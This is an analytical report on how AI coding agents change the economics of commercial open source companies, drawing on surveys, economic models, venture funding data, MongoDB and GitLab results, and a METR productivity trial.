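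Buyers in organisations of every size said their greatest challenge was keeping up with security updates and patches. In organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% of respondents spend at least half their time on maintenance and bug fixes. The Open Source Initiative notes that a fifth of organisations have no set process for dealing with publicly reported security flaws. These organisations already have the code but lack the time or skill to maintain it. Their difficulties are better evidence than the founders' answers about brand for the foundation's claim that the value lies outside the code. They also help explain why support and managed cloud are the two most common revenue models.

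The Linux Foundation's 2025 survey asked 851 people what they want from a support provider. Gerosa and Lawson found that 71% expect a response to critical problems in less than 12 hours. Asked to choose up to three main expectations, 53% of respondents chose guarantees of long-term support and 47% chose fast security patches. Paid support was considered essential by 54% for mission-critical work and by 43% for systems that handle sensitive data.

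Demand for paid support was highest in industries where a failure is expensive. In financial services, 96% considered paid support essential and 83% expected a response within 12 hours. The figures for manufacturing were 97% and 76%. The 96% and 97% are far above the overall 54%, probably because they include everyone who considered paid support essential for at least one purpose.

These numbers probably overstate how many people pay for support. The question about response times referred to "your support provider", which assumes the respondent has one, and people can expect a quick answer without paying for it. The survey's backers also have something to sell. Jon Seager of Canonical, the company behind the Linux system Ubuntu, wrote the foreword, where he recommends Canonical's paid support product for these needs.

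Even so, the answers make the founders' vague word "trust" more specific. Customers want to know that someone will reply at three in the morning, that patches will arrive quickly and that the product will still be maintained in several years. A vendor can put these promises in a contract, and the customer can check whether the vendor keeps them. Brand recognition may get a vendor considered, but it is a poor substitute for any of the three.

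Buyers also seem to pay attention to the people behind a project. Gerosa and Lawson report that 44% of organisations check the health of a project's community when evaluating open source software, while only 31% use automated security testing tools. This supports the founders' view that reputation counts, though organisations may check the community because it is easier to see whether a project has active maintainers than to test its code.

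The demand for fast responses favours large vendors. Answering every critical call within 12 hours, including at weekends, takes a rota of engineers that AWS or Red Hat can fill but a company of six people can't. A small company may therefore lose the support contract to a bigger firm, even if it wrote the software and earned developers' trust.

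## What economic theory predicts when code becomes cheap

AI makes code cheaper to write for the company that leads an open source project, but also for its customers and rivals. Economists can describe several ways this would raise or lower the company's income, but they can't tell from theory alone which effect is largest. Each effect depends on assumptions, some of which researchers have tested.

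### Lower costs and more demand

With AI, the same engineers can write more code, so a company can release features sooner or employ fewer people. This raises profits only if the extra code reaches users and rivals don't use their own savings to cut prices.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code gets released. They matched records of AI use to the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers. By the time developers had autonomous coding agents, AI had raised their commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, but their number of projects by only 50% and their releases by 30%. People still do much of the work between writing code and releasing it. The paper estimates the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. A value that far below 1 means that more of one does little without more of the other.

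In open source, much of that human work is review. Anyone can send a change to an open project, so the company leading it receives AI-written code from strangers as well as from its own staff. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a warning from authors at the ACM, a society for computing professionals, that many projects lack reliable funding for this upkeep. Zhaozhen Li, in a thesis at Singapore Management University, found that generative AI led people to start more open source projects, while output within existing projects stayed flat or fell. Outside contributors were about as willing to help as before, but projects accepted less of what they sent. The decline was clearest in projects affiliated with organisations, which suggests that companies may get less free work from a community than they hope.

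A second possible gain comes from complements, which are products that people use together. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. If AI makes applications cheap to build, people will build more of them, and each may need a database, a server and technical support. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) notes that AI tools now create over 60% of new databases at the hosting company Supabase.

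However, a count of new databases is a poor guide to future revenue, because an application that nobody uses needs hardly any hosting and no support contract. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. Demand may be growing for the tools that firms build for their own staff, which marketplaces don't include.

AI agents could also bring users to a project by choosing its package for them. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) tested six language models on programming questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The models often recommended mature, popular libraries with permissive licences. Established projects can therefore gain users without marketing, but new projects and those under copyleft licences may have trouble getting noticed. The company behind a project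 also needs to turn those users into income. It gains a customer when an agent opens a hosted account, but if the agent installs a free package, the company may have no record of the person the agent works for.

### Customers and rivals that rebuild paid features

The freight firm from the earlier example pays Tarnbase partly for closed features, such as audit records. It could instead run the free database and have an AI agent write those features. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) sets out the costs such a customer has to compare. The cost of buying includes the price, integration, administration and lock-in. The cost of building includes writing the software, checking it, moving to it, hosting it, maintaining it and the expected cost of failures. The paper also includes factors that are hard to price, such as control and trust, which can favour either choice.

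Suppose a firm pays $50,000 a year for the closed features, or $150,000 over three years. Hiring programmers to write replacements would cost $200,000, so the firm should keep buying. With AI, writing the replacements costs $10,000, checking them costs $30,000, and maintaining them for three years costs $75,000. A 5% chance of a failure that costs $500,000 adds $25,000, for a total of $140,000, so the firm should build. But if the chance of failure is 10%, the total is $165,000 and the firm should keep buying. This holds even if the AI writes the code for free, because the other costs come to $155,000.

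Some customers have already chosen to build software instead of buying it. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2026 in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because its own staff could make what they needed with coding agents. Those purchases could have been small tools or large contracts. In US national accounts, however, purchased packaged software rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. Those accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so a tool that an agent builds in an afternoon adds very little to the figure.

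In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) expects firms to build simple utilities and custom applications that set them apart from competitors, and to keep buying regulated and critical systems. The paid features in open core products can fall into both groups. For example, a log of who changed which record is simple to write, but a bank may need to show a regulator that the log is complete.

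Rivals can also use AI to rebuild a product, reproducing its behaviour without copying its code, which Bleasel calls a "slop fork". A licence covers the code, so it may not prevent this. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, an open source library, rewrote it with Anthropic's Claude and moved it from a copyleft licence to a permissive one. The library's original author objected that this was not a clean-room rewrite, meaning one by people who have not seen the old code. An open source lawyer saw no basis for keeping the old licence, but no court had ruled by the end of October. If such rewrites are lawful, they would threaten dual licensing, because its customers pay for an exemption from copyleft that they could get by rewriting the code.

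Companies that publish their code make their software easier to rebuild, since they usually publish their tests as well. An agent can use those tests as an exact list of what the new program must do. In October 2026, agents run by the developer Theo Browne translated Microsoft's TypeScript compiler into another programming language, and the new version passed nearly all of the original's tests.

Competitors could always copy the open part of a product for free, so the risk to a company is that they rebuild the parts it keeps closed. Some of those parts are worth more than others. An employee of the database company Neon rebuilt its web console in about half a day for around $100, to argue that customers were paying for the service behind it. A rival that copies the console still has to keep thousands of databases running.

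### The model in "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source"

A company can lose income even if nobody rebuilds its software. Many projects advertise their paid products in their documentation, and a person whose AI agent does the reading never sees the advertisement. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, a paper by the economists Miklós Koren, Gábor Békés, Julian Hinz and Aaron Lohmann dated 23 January 2026, presents a formal model of the consequences. It uses "vibe coding" to mean building software through an AI agent that selects and assembles the packages. The paper also appeared in the discussion series of the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists.

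Developers in the model first decide whether to build a package, and they bear the cost of building it before they know how good it will be. Most packages turn out mediocre and a few are excellent. Once developers see the quality, they decide whether to publish. Publishing has a fixed cost for documentation and upkeep, so they publish only if they expect enough users to cover it.

Users pick a package and then decide whether to work with it directly or through an agent. The share who use an agent is

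v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

where ζ is how productive the agent is compared with direct use, and θ is how readily people switch between the two. If both are equally productive, ζ is 1 and half the users choose the agent. With θ = 3, an agent that is a third more productive attracts about 70% of them.

Maintainers earn a reward for each user who deals with the project directly. It stands for anything such contact can lead to, including consulting work, job offers and sales of paid extras. Users who come through an agent bring in nothing, so the average reward per user is

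π = π₀(1 − v)

where π₀ is the reward before AI. At v = 0.7, maintainers lose 70% of their income per user. AI also lowers their costs, because developers build new software out of existing packages and agents make those packages easier to use. In the authors' calibration, this saves only about 12% of development costs. The loss of income is much larger, so developers start fewer projects. With fewer packages to build on, development becomes more expensive again, which discourages still more of them.

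The paper's formulas and preferred parameters give the following results at v = 0.7. The short-run column covers the paper's case where developers build with AI but users still deal with projects directly.

| Change from the world without AI | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages published | 0% | −70% |
| Average quality of published packages | +5% | −5% |
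| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

The short-run column is the closest thing to an opposing model. No later formal model seems to have reached the opposite result. The assumed fall in development costs is the same in both columns, so their results differ because of how people use the packages and whether that use still pays the maintainers.

The long-run losses in quality and user benefit also require people to switch between using a package directly and using it through an agent more readily than they switch between packages. This seems reasonable, since both ways give people the same software. However, the paper has no direct estimate of how readily people switch packages and uses a figure from research on video games instead.

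They also calculate that for as many projects to start as before, income per user could fall by only about 11%. If agent users pay nothing, maintainers would have to get 84% of their income from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as enterprise licences or grants.

That target is stricter than users need. According to the same formulas, users would be as well off as before if income per user fell by 45%. Many projects would disappear, but agents would make the remaining packages more useful. About 35% of income from enterprise licences, grants and similar sources would then be enough.

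The model also holds the number of users fixed, so it leaves out user growth, one of the main reasons to expect a gain. If 70% of users went through agents, the user base would have to nearly triple for as many projects to start as before.

### Replies to the model

Chad Whitacre, who worked at the software company Sentry, wrote the fullest reply, *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money* (2026). He accepts that agents threaten companies that sell through their documentation, but says the economists have mistaken one business model for open source itself, which he regards as a way for communities to develop software. His main example is OpenClaw, which its creator wrote with AI. It became the 14th most popular project on GitHub in three months, and its creator is giving it to a foundation instead of building a company on it.

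This is a fair objection to the paper's title, but commercial open source companies still have reason to worry, because their income depends on the kind of business model that Whitacre agrees is under threat.

Koren and colleagues propose that AI platforms share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how much their software is used, as Spotify does with musicians. Whitacre once suggested something similar, a charge for open source on cloud providers' invoices, and discussed it with a couple of companies. Those discussions convinced him that the coordination would be very difficult.

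*Will "Vibe Coding" Kill Open Source?*, a blogger's reply, disputes the premise that projects earn money through user participation. The Linux Foundation's survey lends some weight to this objection, since paid support and hosting were the most common sources of revenue. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that they left out a separate enterprise software sector, where companies can charge directly for access. But large contracts often begin with a developer who found the product alone, as Tarnbase's did. If the freight firm's engineer had asked an agent for a database, Tarnbase might never have learned that the firm existed. Enterprise income may therefore depend more on direct contact than it appears to, with the effect of losing that contact showing up a year or so later.

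There is some evidence that use of a software project can grow without a matching rise in users' contact with it. According to *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, a press article excerpted on the forum Tildes, Koren's team also ran experiments with six coding models. Packages that the models often recommended gained many downloads, but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. Similarly, Tailwind, a web design toolkit, lost documentation traffic while its use grew.

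### A company that sells through its documentation

Larkform, a hypothetical company, gives away a toolkit for building web forms and sells a set of extras for $500 a year. All 100,000 of its users read its documentation, and 2% of those readers buy the extras, so it has 2,000 customers and $1 million in annual revenue.

AI agents then begin recommending the toolkit, and the number of users doubles to 200,000. But 70% of them now use the toolkit through an agent, so visits fall to 60,000. Larkform's income depends on how many of the 140,000 agent users pay.

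| Share of agent users who pay | Customers from documentation | Customers through agents | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 0 | $600,000 |
| 0.57% | 1,200 | 800 | $1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 1,400 | $1,300,000 |

If no agent users pay, Larkform loses 40% of its revenue while its user base doubles. Cheaper development wouldn't make up for the loss. If the company used to spend $800,000 a year, a 12% saving would be $96,000, less than a quarter of the lost revenue. To recover through growth alone, Larkform would need about 333,000 users.

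But Larkform breaks even if only 0.57% of agent users pay, less than a third of the rate among visitors. A company that sells hosting may easily reach that rate, because the agent needs somewhere to put the application and can open an account. Extras are harder to sell to agent users, because the agent could write something similar itself. The 2% rate among visitors may also rise. If casual visitors switch to agents first, the people who still read the documentation will be more serious, and a larger share of them may buy.

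### Why trust could be scarce when code is not

The economist George Akerlof's 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"* explains how hidden quality can ruin a market, using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. When they withdraw, average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more of the better cars leave the market.

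Software can work the same way. Suppose a reliable database is worth $100,000 to a buyer and an unreliable one $20,000, and the buyer can't tell them apart. A vendor needs $70,000 to build and support a reliable one. If 80% of the databases on sale are reliable, the average database is worth $84,000 and the reliable vendor can stay in business. Then suppose AI lets anyone produce a convincing website, full documentation and a program that works in the demonstration, and the reliable share drops to 50%. The average value falls to $60,000, and the reliable vendor can no longer cover its costs.

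Akerlof saw guarantees and brand names as remedies. A brand lets buyers punish a seller who disappoints them by taking their future business elsewhere. A vendor with a long record of fixing faults can therefore charge close to the full $100,000, and a newcomer can't generate that record with AI. This could be why 57% of the survey's respondents named brand recognition and trust as their top competitive advantage.

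The argument holds only if AI lowers the cost of looking reliable by more than it lowers the cost of being reliable. If AI also cut the reliable vendor's costs from $70,000 to $55,000, that vendor could stay in business even when half the databases on sale were bad.

Akerlof's argument also assumes that buyers can't judge quality, which holds less well for open source than for used cars because anyone can read the code. In practice, few buyers have the time or skill, but AI could read it for them. Early in 2026, an engineer at the cloud company Cloudflare used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular open source web framework, in about a week. By Bleasel's account, Vercel, the company behind Next.js, reported seven security flaws in the rebuild during its first week, and the security company Hacktron found 24. Vercel had an obvious motive to look for them. The rebuild had hidden flaws, as Akerlof's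 argument would suggest, but outsiders found many of them within days.

Making code easier to inspect also helps attackers. The scheduling company Cal.com closed its code in April 2026, arguing that AI scanners had made open code much easier to attack. Discourse, which makes forum software, disagreed and stayed open. If defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, openness should make a product more trustworthy, but a small company that is slow to release updates might be safer keeping its code closed.

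Even a perfect inspection of today's code wouldn't show whether the vendor will patch next year's flaws, answer the phone at night or keep the same licence. As inspection gets cheaper, a vendor's reputation should therefore become less valuable as evidence of good code but stay valuable as evidence of how the vendor will behave. That evidence matters most for support and hosting, where the buyer depends on the vendor's staff every day.

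Reputation is also useful only if it is hard to fake. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) bought GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, for a random selection of new Python packages. The stars had no detectable effect on downloads or any measure of developer engagement. Developers apparently don't choose new packages by their stars alone, so a newcomer can't build a reputation just by buying them. The experiment doesn't show how much a real reputation is worth.

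### Brand trust in the market for AI models

Frank Nagle, the Linux Foundation's chief economist, has studied a market in which buyers can compare price and performance quite easily. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) introduces his working paper with Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech, which uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many AI models. According to MIT Sloan's summary, open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and cost 87% less to run, yet closed models processed nearly 80% of the tokens, the word-sized units in which providers measure use. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving demand to the best-value models would save about $25 billion a year.

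In a February 2026 talk, Nagle blamed the gap on switching costs, brand trust, perceived risk and friction inside organisations, according to All Things Open's *Open source is critical infrastructure, not just a development model*. There is no separate estimate of how much brand trust contributes. Some buyers may also have good reasons to pay more, since a model that is 10% worse on benchmarks could be useless for their hardest tasks.

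The finding suggests that buyers will pay far more for a brand they know. But the brands that benefited belonged to closed vendors, so an open source company can't assume that publishing its code will win it the same loyalty.

The loyalty doesn't seem to have lasted, either. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post on investor Tomasz Tunguz's blog, puts open models at 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that it could classify as open or closed. The two counts may differ in method, but that probably doesn't explain a rise this large from about 20%. Many buyers evidently stopped paying extra for a familiar name once they had tried the alternatives. It helped that OpenRouter's users can change models in minutes, whereas the freight firm would need months to move its shipment records out of Tarnbase.

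## What investment data and company accounts show

Investment records and company accounts help show whether AI is making commercial open source companies richer or poorer, which theory alone can't establish. These figures don't depend on what founders think of AI. Investment records show how much companies raised and what buyers paid for them, and publicly traded companies publish their revenue every quarter.

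The Linux Foundation's 2025 edition is the largest study of such records. Serena published the financial part in April 2025. In August, the foundation republished it with an analysis of the companies' public code, in partnership with the Commercial Open Source Startup Alliance (COSSA), a new group for founders and investors.

### How the 2025 edition compared companies

Boysel and colleagues followed more than 800 venture-backed open source companies from their first investment round. The figures cover 2000 to 2024 and come from PitchBook, which sells data on private deals. The study compared these companies with closed-source software companies, adjusting for founding year, location and sector. Location matters because large late-stage investments are easier to find in the United States, where 65% of the open source companies had their headquarters, compared with 33% of software companies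 in general.

Start-ups usually raise venture capital in stages, beginning with a seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. The median valuation of open source companies was 1.6 times that of closed-source companies at Series A and 1.23 times at Series B. Open source companies also raised larger rounds, by 45% at seed and 33% at Series A.

Commercial open source companies reached Series A 20% faster than closed-source companies and Series B 34% faster. The Linux Foundation put both numbers at the top of its press release, but the Series A figure is much more reliable. The researchers repeated the comparison with 100 different control groups. The usual standard is 95% confidence, and they report above 99% for the Series A figure but only above 80% for Series B.

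Open source companies with seed funding were also 91% more likely than closed-source ones to reach Series A. Tech.eu's *Serena study shows Open Source beats proprietary in funding speed* misreported this as 91% of them reaching Series A. The study's own chart shows 74%, which implies about 39% for closed-source companies. This comparison may be the study's most useful result, because companies that ran out of money lower the rates. However, it covers companies that raised seed money between 2015 and 2017, well before AI could write much code.

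The most striking results concern exits, when a company lists on a stock exchange or finds a buyer and its investors can get their money back.

| Median | Open source | Closed source |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation at listing | $1.3 billion | $171 million |
| Price at acquisition | $482 million | $34 million |
| Time to listing | 8 years | 5.6 years |
| Time to acquisition | 5 years | 5 years |

The foundation summarised the first two rows as showing that valuations were 7 times greater at listing and 14 times greater at acquisition. Lavergne wrote in the report that there was no evidence of a longer time to exit, which is true of acquisitions but not of listings.

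### Does openness explain the gap at exit?

Only about 12% of the open source companies had reached an exit, and the medians cover just those companies. An investor who backs a random open source start-up therefore shouldn't expect anything like $482 million.

It is also unclear which companies the medians cover. A note under the exit chart limits the comparison to American infrastructure companies "founded after 2018", where infrastructure means software that other software runs on, such as databases. The data end in 2024, so none of those companies could have been more than six years old. Yet the text beside the chart gives eight years as the median time for open source companies to go public.

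Sifted's *Europe's open-source startups lose out on funding frenzy* (2025) reports that the same medians come from 110 exits since 2000 and names GitLab's 2021 listing as the largest. GitLab has been in business since 2014, so it would fail the test in the note.

The note may contain a slip. If Boysel and colleagues meant companies that exited after 2018, for example, the error would matter little. It would be more serious if they had applied the limit only to the closed-source group, because they would then have compared mature open source companies with closed-source companies that went public unusually young. They don't explain the mismatch, but they partly address the concern about age by reporting that time to listing accounted for 3% of the variation in valuations among closed-source companies and none among open source ones.

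The amount of money a company raised before listing matters much more, accounting for 63% of the variation in valuation among closed-source companies. There was no significant difference between open source and closed-source companies in valuation per dollar raised, but there were so few listings that the test could easily have missed a real one. If there really is no difference, much of the sevenfold gap must come from open source companies having raised more money before they listed. Openness might still explain why investors gave them the money.

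The evidence on acquisitions is stronger. Each extra dollar raised was associated with a sale price $6.55 higher for open source companies and $0.81 higher for closed-source ones, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The main weakness is missing prices. The report lists 25 purchases by eight of the most active buyers, and 7 have no disclosed price. Buyers are more likely to leave the prices of small deals undisclosed, so the median price of all acquisitions is probably lower than $482 million. The same must be true of the closed-source figure, and it is hard to know which would fall further.

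Even a perfectly measured gap wouldn't show that openness caused it. Founders tend to choose open source for products that programmers can try on their own, such as databases and developer tools, and the leader in such a market can become very valuable whatever its licence. Matching companies by sector removes some of this problem, but the study has only seven sectors, so a database and a reporting tool could both count as "data". The researchers also used a language model to sort companies into these sectors.

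Some founders quoted in the report doubt that openness matters much to investors. Bertrand Diard, who co-founded the data company Talend and took it public in 2016, says the open source label may describe a company's origin but "doesn't define your exit". Bailey Pumfleet of Cal.com says investors cared mainly about the health of the business. His company closed its code the following year.

### xAI, Databricks and the $26.4 billion

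Open source companies raised $26.4 billion in 2024, according to the study, far more than the average of about $9 billion a year since 2019. But 78% of that went to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which raised $11.1 billion, and Databricks, which raised $9.5 billion.

Without them, the other companies raised about $5.8 billion in the record year of 2024, close to the average of about $5.5 billion a year for all companies from 2019 to 2023. That average is calculated from the published figures. Six years at $9 billion make $54 billion, and subtracting 2024 leaves $27.6 billion for the other five years. The number of deals fell to 211, from an average of about 258 in the previous five years. The funding comparison is slightly unfair to 2024, because the earlier totals include Databricks' earlier rounds, but the figures don't suggest a boom.

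Neither company fits the usual meaning of open source well. xAI has released the weights of some of its models, and Databricks sells a largely closed platform built around open projects. A post titled *"The Open Source Payoff" report by Serene Capital*, on the forum of the Indian free software group FOSS United, called the study's broad definition "practically open-washing" and said counting these two was a stretch.

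The most common licences in the companies' code repositories were Apache 2.0 (32%) and MIT (24%), both permissive, but 19% of the repositories had no licence, so nobody else may reuse their code.

On the Linux news site LWN, a reader called Flozza (2025), in *Everything is awesome*, dismissed the report as marketing because it contained no bad news. A co-author replied that the report naturally emphasises what investors care about and "should not be read as a full industry audit", and promised more on licence changes and company failures in later editions. The co-author also said the study includes a company if its core product is open source and the company makes money from it. That rule is stricter than the one in the report, and xAI would have trouble meeting it.

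The broad definition distorts the funding total more than the medians, because a single $9.5 billion round raises the total by that amount but hardly moves a median. Neither xAI nor Databricks had exited by the end of 2024.

### Contributors and valuations

The second half of the study covers 6,432 public GitHub repositories from June 2022 to May 2025. Boysel and colleagues asked whether companies with more active projects had higher valuations. They used Spearman's correlation, which ranks companies on both measures and compares the rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

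| Correlation with valuation | First round | Second and third rounds | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contributors | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Contributing organisations | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| GitHub stars | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.29 |

The number of contributors poorly predicts what investors will pay for a young company. Serena's original study reached a similar conclusion about GitHub stars, and found that up to 35% of infrastructure companies raised seed money with little or no following on the platform.

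The correlation is moderate for later rounds, but company size could explain much of it. The researchers added up contributors across all of a company's repositories, so a company with 500 engineers and 40 projects will rank high on contributors and probably on valuation too. Many of the contributors may be its own employees. The researchers caution in a footnote against using community measures alone to predict a company's value. But in the conclusion they call community health "a leading indicator of commercial success", which is a stronger claim than their table supports.

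They also compared projects before and after 471 funding rounds. On average, the number of contributors rose by 27% and releases became 52% more frequent. Trifiro (2025), in *The Data Is In*, called investment "a powerful catalyst for community growth". He co-wrote the study and founded COSSA, which promotes commercial open source companies.

Growth after a funding round is weak evidence that the funding caused it. Young projects often grow anyway, and investors look for the ones that are already growing. Unlike the financial half of the study, this part had no control group. A better test would compare these projects with similar ones whose companies tried to raise money at the same time and failed.

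The most dramatic numbers are also the least reliable. The foundation's press release reported an eightfold increase in dependent projects (other software that uses the company's code) and a sevenfold increase in package downloads. The researchers had no historical download figures. They found that companies with 1% more dependent projects had about 0.9% more downloads, and used that ratio to estimate the increase in downloads from the increase in dependent projects, so the download figure is mostly a restatement of the dependent-project figure.

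The first number is an average, so a few very large values can dominate it. The median repository in the sample had 24 dependent projects, while the mean was 7,345 and the maximum was more than 14 million.

### Money raised since 2024

The 2025 edition provides almost no evidence of AI's effect on these companies because its financial data end before autonomous coding agents came into wide use. The 2026 edition used a Linux Foundation survey instead of investment records. Later funding figures are less complete and depend even more on which companies count as open source.

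The data company Synaptic, using a narrow count, puts 2025 funding for open source AI start-ups at more than $3.5 billion. A count using the 2025 edition's definition would be much larger. It would include, for example, the French model developer Mistral, which raised one of the two largest AI rounds of the third quarter of 2025 (S&P Global, 2025).

The definition could affect the 2026 total more than everything else combined. TechCrunch's *Here are the 55 US AI startups that have raised $100M* mentions that xAI announced a $20 billion round. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its models, was set to raise $7.4 billion, according to Ibrahim in *COSS Weekly*, an industry newsletter. Those two rounds would come to $27.4 billion, more than the 2024 total.

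Smaller companies have also raised money on good terms. Supabase was valued at $5 billion when it raised $100 million in 2025, and Ibrahim reports that it raised another $500 million at a $10 billion valuation. An investment from SAP doubled the valuation of n8n, which makes software for automating office work, to $5.2 billion. RadixArk, which builds open infrastructure for AI, launched with $100 million in seed funding. These examples can't show how the typical company is doing, because newsletters rarely report failed attempts to raise money.

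Investors put most of their venture capital into AI of every kind in 2025. OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) reports that deals above $100 million made up about 73% of the AI total. In Carta's *State of Private Markets*, which covers start-ups that use Carta's software to track their shares, AI companies at Series E or later were valued 193% higher than other companies, or nearly three times as high.

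An open source company can therefore become more valuable without selling more if investors see it as an AI company. Supabase's higher valuation shows that investors expect AI to increase its income, and they are risking their own money on that belief. But it is a forecast, and investors have been wrong about technology before.

### MongoDB and GitLab in late 2026

Revenue shows what customers have already paid for. The comparison started with three listed companies, MongoDB, Elastic and GitLab, which were chosen before their figures were examined so that the results wouldn't influence the choice. Elastic was later dropped for lack of current figures.

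MongoDB licenses its database under the Server Side Public License, which the Open Source Initiative rejects, but the 2025 edition treats the company as a commercial open source success. GitLab is an open core company whose product lets teams store, test and release their code. Both companies' latest quarter ended on 31 October 2026.

| | MongoDB | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for the quarter | $781.7 million | $293.6 million |
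| Growth over a year earlier | 24% | 20.2% |
| Operating result | $34.1 million profit | $41.1 million loss |

MongoDB's growth slowed from 30% in the previous quarter, and its shares fell more than 9% after it announced the new figures. Wheatley (2026), in *MongoDB beats expectations but its stock tanks on slower growth rate*, reports that Atlas, the hosted service, grew by 29%, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Growth in the group that includes Enterprise Advanced, the version customers run on their own machines, fell from 36% to 10%.

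These rates imply that Atlas brings in about three quarters of MongoDB's revenue. The slowdown therefore came from the smaller part of the business, where revenue tends to be uneven because the company can book part of a long contract's revenue at the start.

Dev Ittycheria, MongoDB's interim chief executive, said the results reflected the database's role in customers' core systems and in AI applications. He also cited new products for AI agents as a reason for confidence. But MongoDB doesn't report AI revenue separately. If AI agents were creating large numbers of busy new databases on Atlas, Atlas's growth should have picked up, but it stayed at 29%. AI may have brought in new customers while older ones cut back, or it may have made little difference.

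EconoTimes' *MongoDB Raises Fiscal 2027 Outlook as Revenue Grows 24%* (2026) reports that services brought in $24 million, or 3% of MongoDB's revenue. That share is small given that the 2026 survey found services to be the most common source of income, but MongoDB also includes support in many of its subscriptions.

Paid use of GitLab's Duo Agent Platform, on which customers run AI agents, grew by more than 80% in a single quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GitLab Q3 2027* (2026). That percentage doesn't show how much money is involved, since a rise from $1 million to $1.8 million would also be 80% growth. Management gave much of the credit for the quarter to Flex, a payment plan under which customers commit to a sum and use it up as they go. More than 1,800 customers have signed up for Flex.

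The article also says that GitLab's "Net ARR" grew by 56%. ARR is annual recurring revenue, which can hardly have grown that much when the company's revenue rose by 20%. The figure must refer to the new recurring revenue GitLab added in the quarter, compared with what it added a year before. That increase still suggests that growth may speed up.

Customers who were already paying GitLab a year ago now spend 19% more on average. Total revenue rose by about 20%, so nearly all of the growth seems to have come from existing customers. This fits the founders' view that trust is valuable, because these customers know the company and are buying more from it. But the figures would be the same if they were paying higher prices because leaving is too much trouble.

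GitLab's accounts also give reason for caution about AI revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell during the quarter. Every task an AI agent performs uses computing power, which costs money, so revenue from agents may be less profitable than revenue from ordinary subscriptions. The fall could have other causes. EconoTimes' *GitLab Reports $293.61 Million in Q3 Revenue as Non-GAAP EPS Beats Estimate* (2026) puts subscription growth at 22.5%, so the older business was also healthy.

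Including Databricks would give a more positive picture. The company, which is still private, reported annualised revenue of $6.9 billion, up more than 80% in a year, according to Chinstrap Community's *COSS Weekly*. Adding it after seeing that figure would defeat the purpose of choosing companies in advance, but its growth shows that commercial open source companies can perform very differently and that two listed companies can't represent the rest.

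### Telling AI's effect apart from everything else

Suppose Tarnbase's revenue rises from $10 million to $12 million in a year. AI agents open hosted accounts worth $1.5 million, while customers who use AI to write their own audit records cancel contracts worth $1 million. Another $1.5 million in growth would have come without AI. Tarnbase's accounts show only the total increase of $2 million, and a company unaffected by AI could report the same increase.

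The founder of Tarnbase might be able to tell the difference, because she has heard customers explain why they cancelled and knows which engineers are getting more done. A survey can collect this kind of knowledge and the reasons behind a licence change. It can also reach companies that investors don't track and that aren't listed on a stock market, which probably make up most of the 2026 sample. The founder's answer would still be a judgement about what would have happened without AI, and she may overrate a tool she has just paid for.

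Company accounts are better than a survey for finding out how much money is involved. Auditors check revenue figures once a year, and a listed company can get into legal trouble for inventing them. Investment records can also include companies that have failed, as the study's figures on seed funding do. If AI were destroying open source start-ups, a smaller share of those that raised seed money in 2024 would reach Series A than in earlier years. Anyone with PitchBook data could check this, but they would also need to compare the results with the closed-source control group, because a general shortage of venture capital would have the same effect.

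The two kinds of evidence would be more useful together. The Linux Foundation already asks respondents how much revenue they have. If it also asked how fast their revenue had grown, it could compare growth at companies that credit AI with a benefit to growth at companies that don't. Faster growth in the first group wouldn't prove that AI caused it, because growing companies can afford more AI tools and have happier founders. But if both groups were growing at the same rate, the benefits would probably be small or not yet reflected in sales.

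## How reported benefits of AI compare with measured ones

Nobody can observe how a company would have done without AI. But researchers can measure AI's effect on single programming tasks by letting developers use it on some and forbidding it on others. They can also ask the developers how much they think AI helped, and compare the answers with the measured effect.

### Developers who misjudged AI's effect

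METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of this kind from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large open source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

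Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. For example, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 minutes without it, but a developer who believed in the 20% reduction would have guessed 149. Outside experts were even further off, with economists forecasting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

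The developers misjudged how much difference AI made, even though they had recorded their own time on each task and so had the figures to work it out. They were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longest. A founder has to make the same judgement about a whole company, usually without a record of hours or any similar work done without AI.

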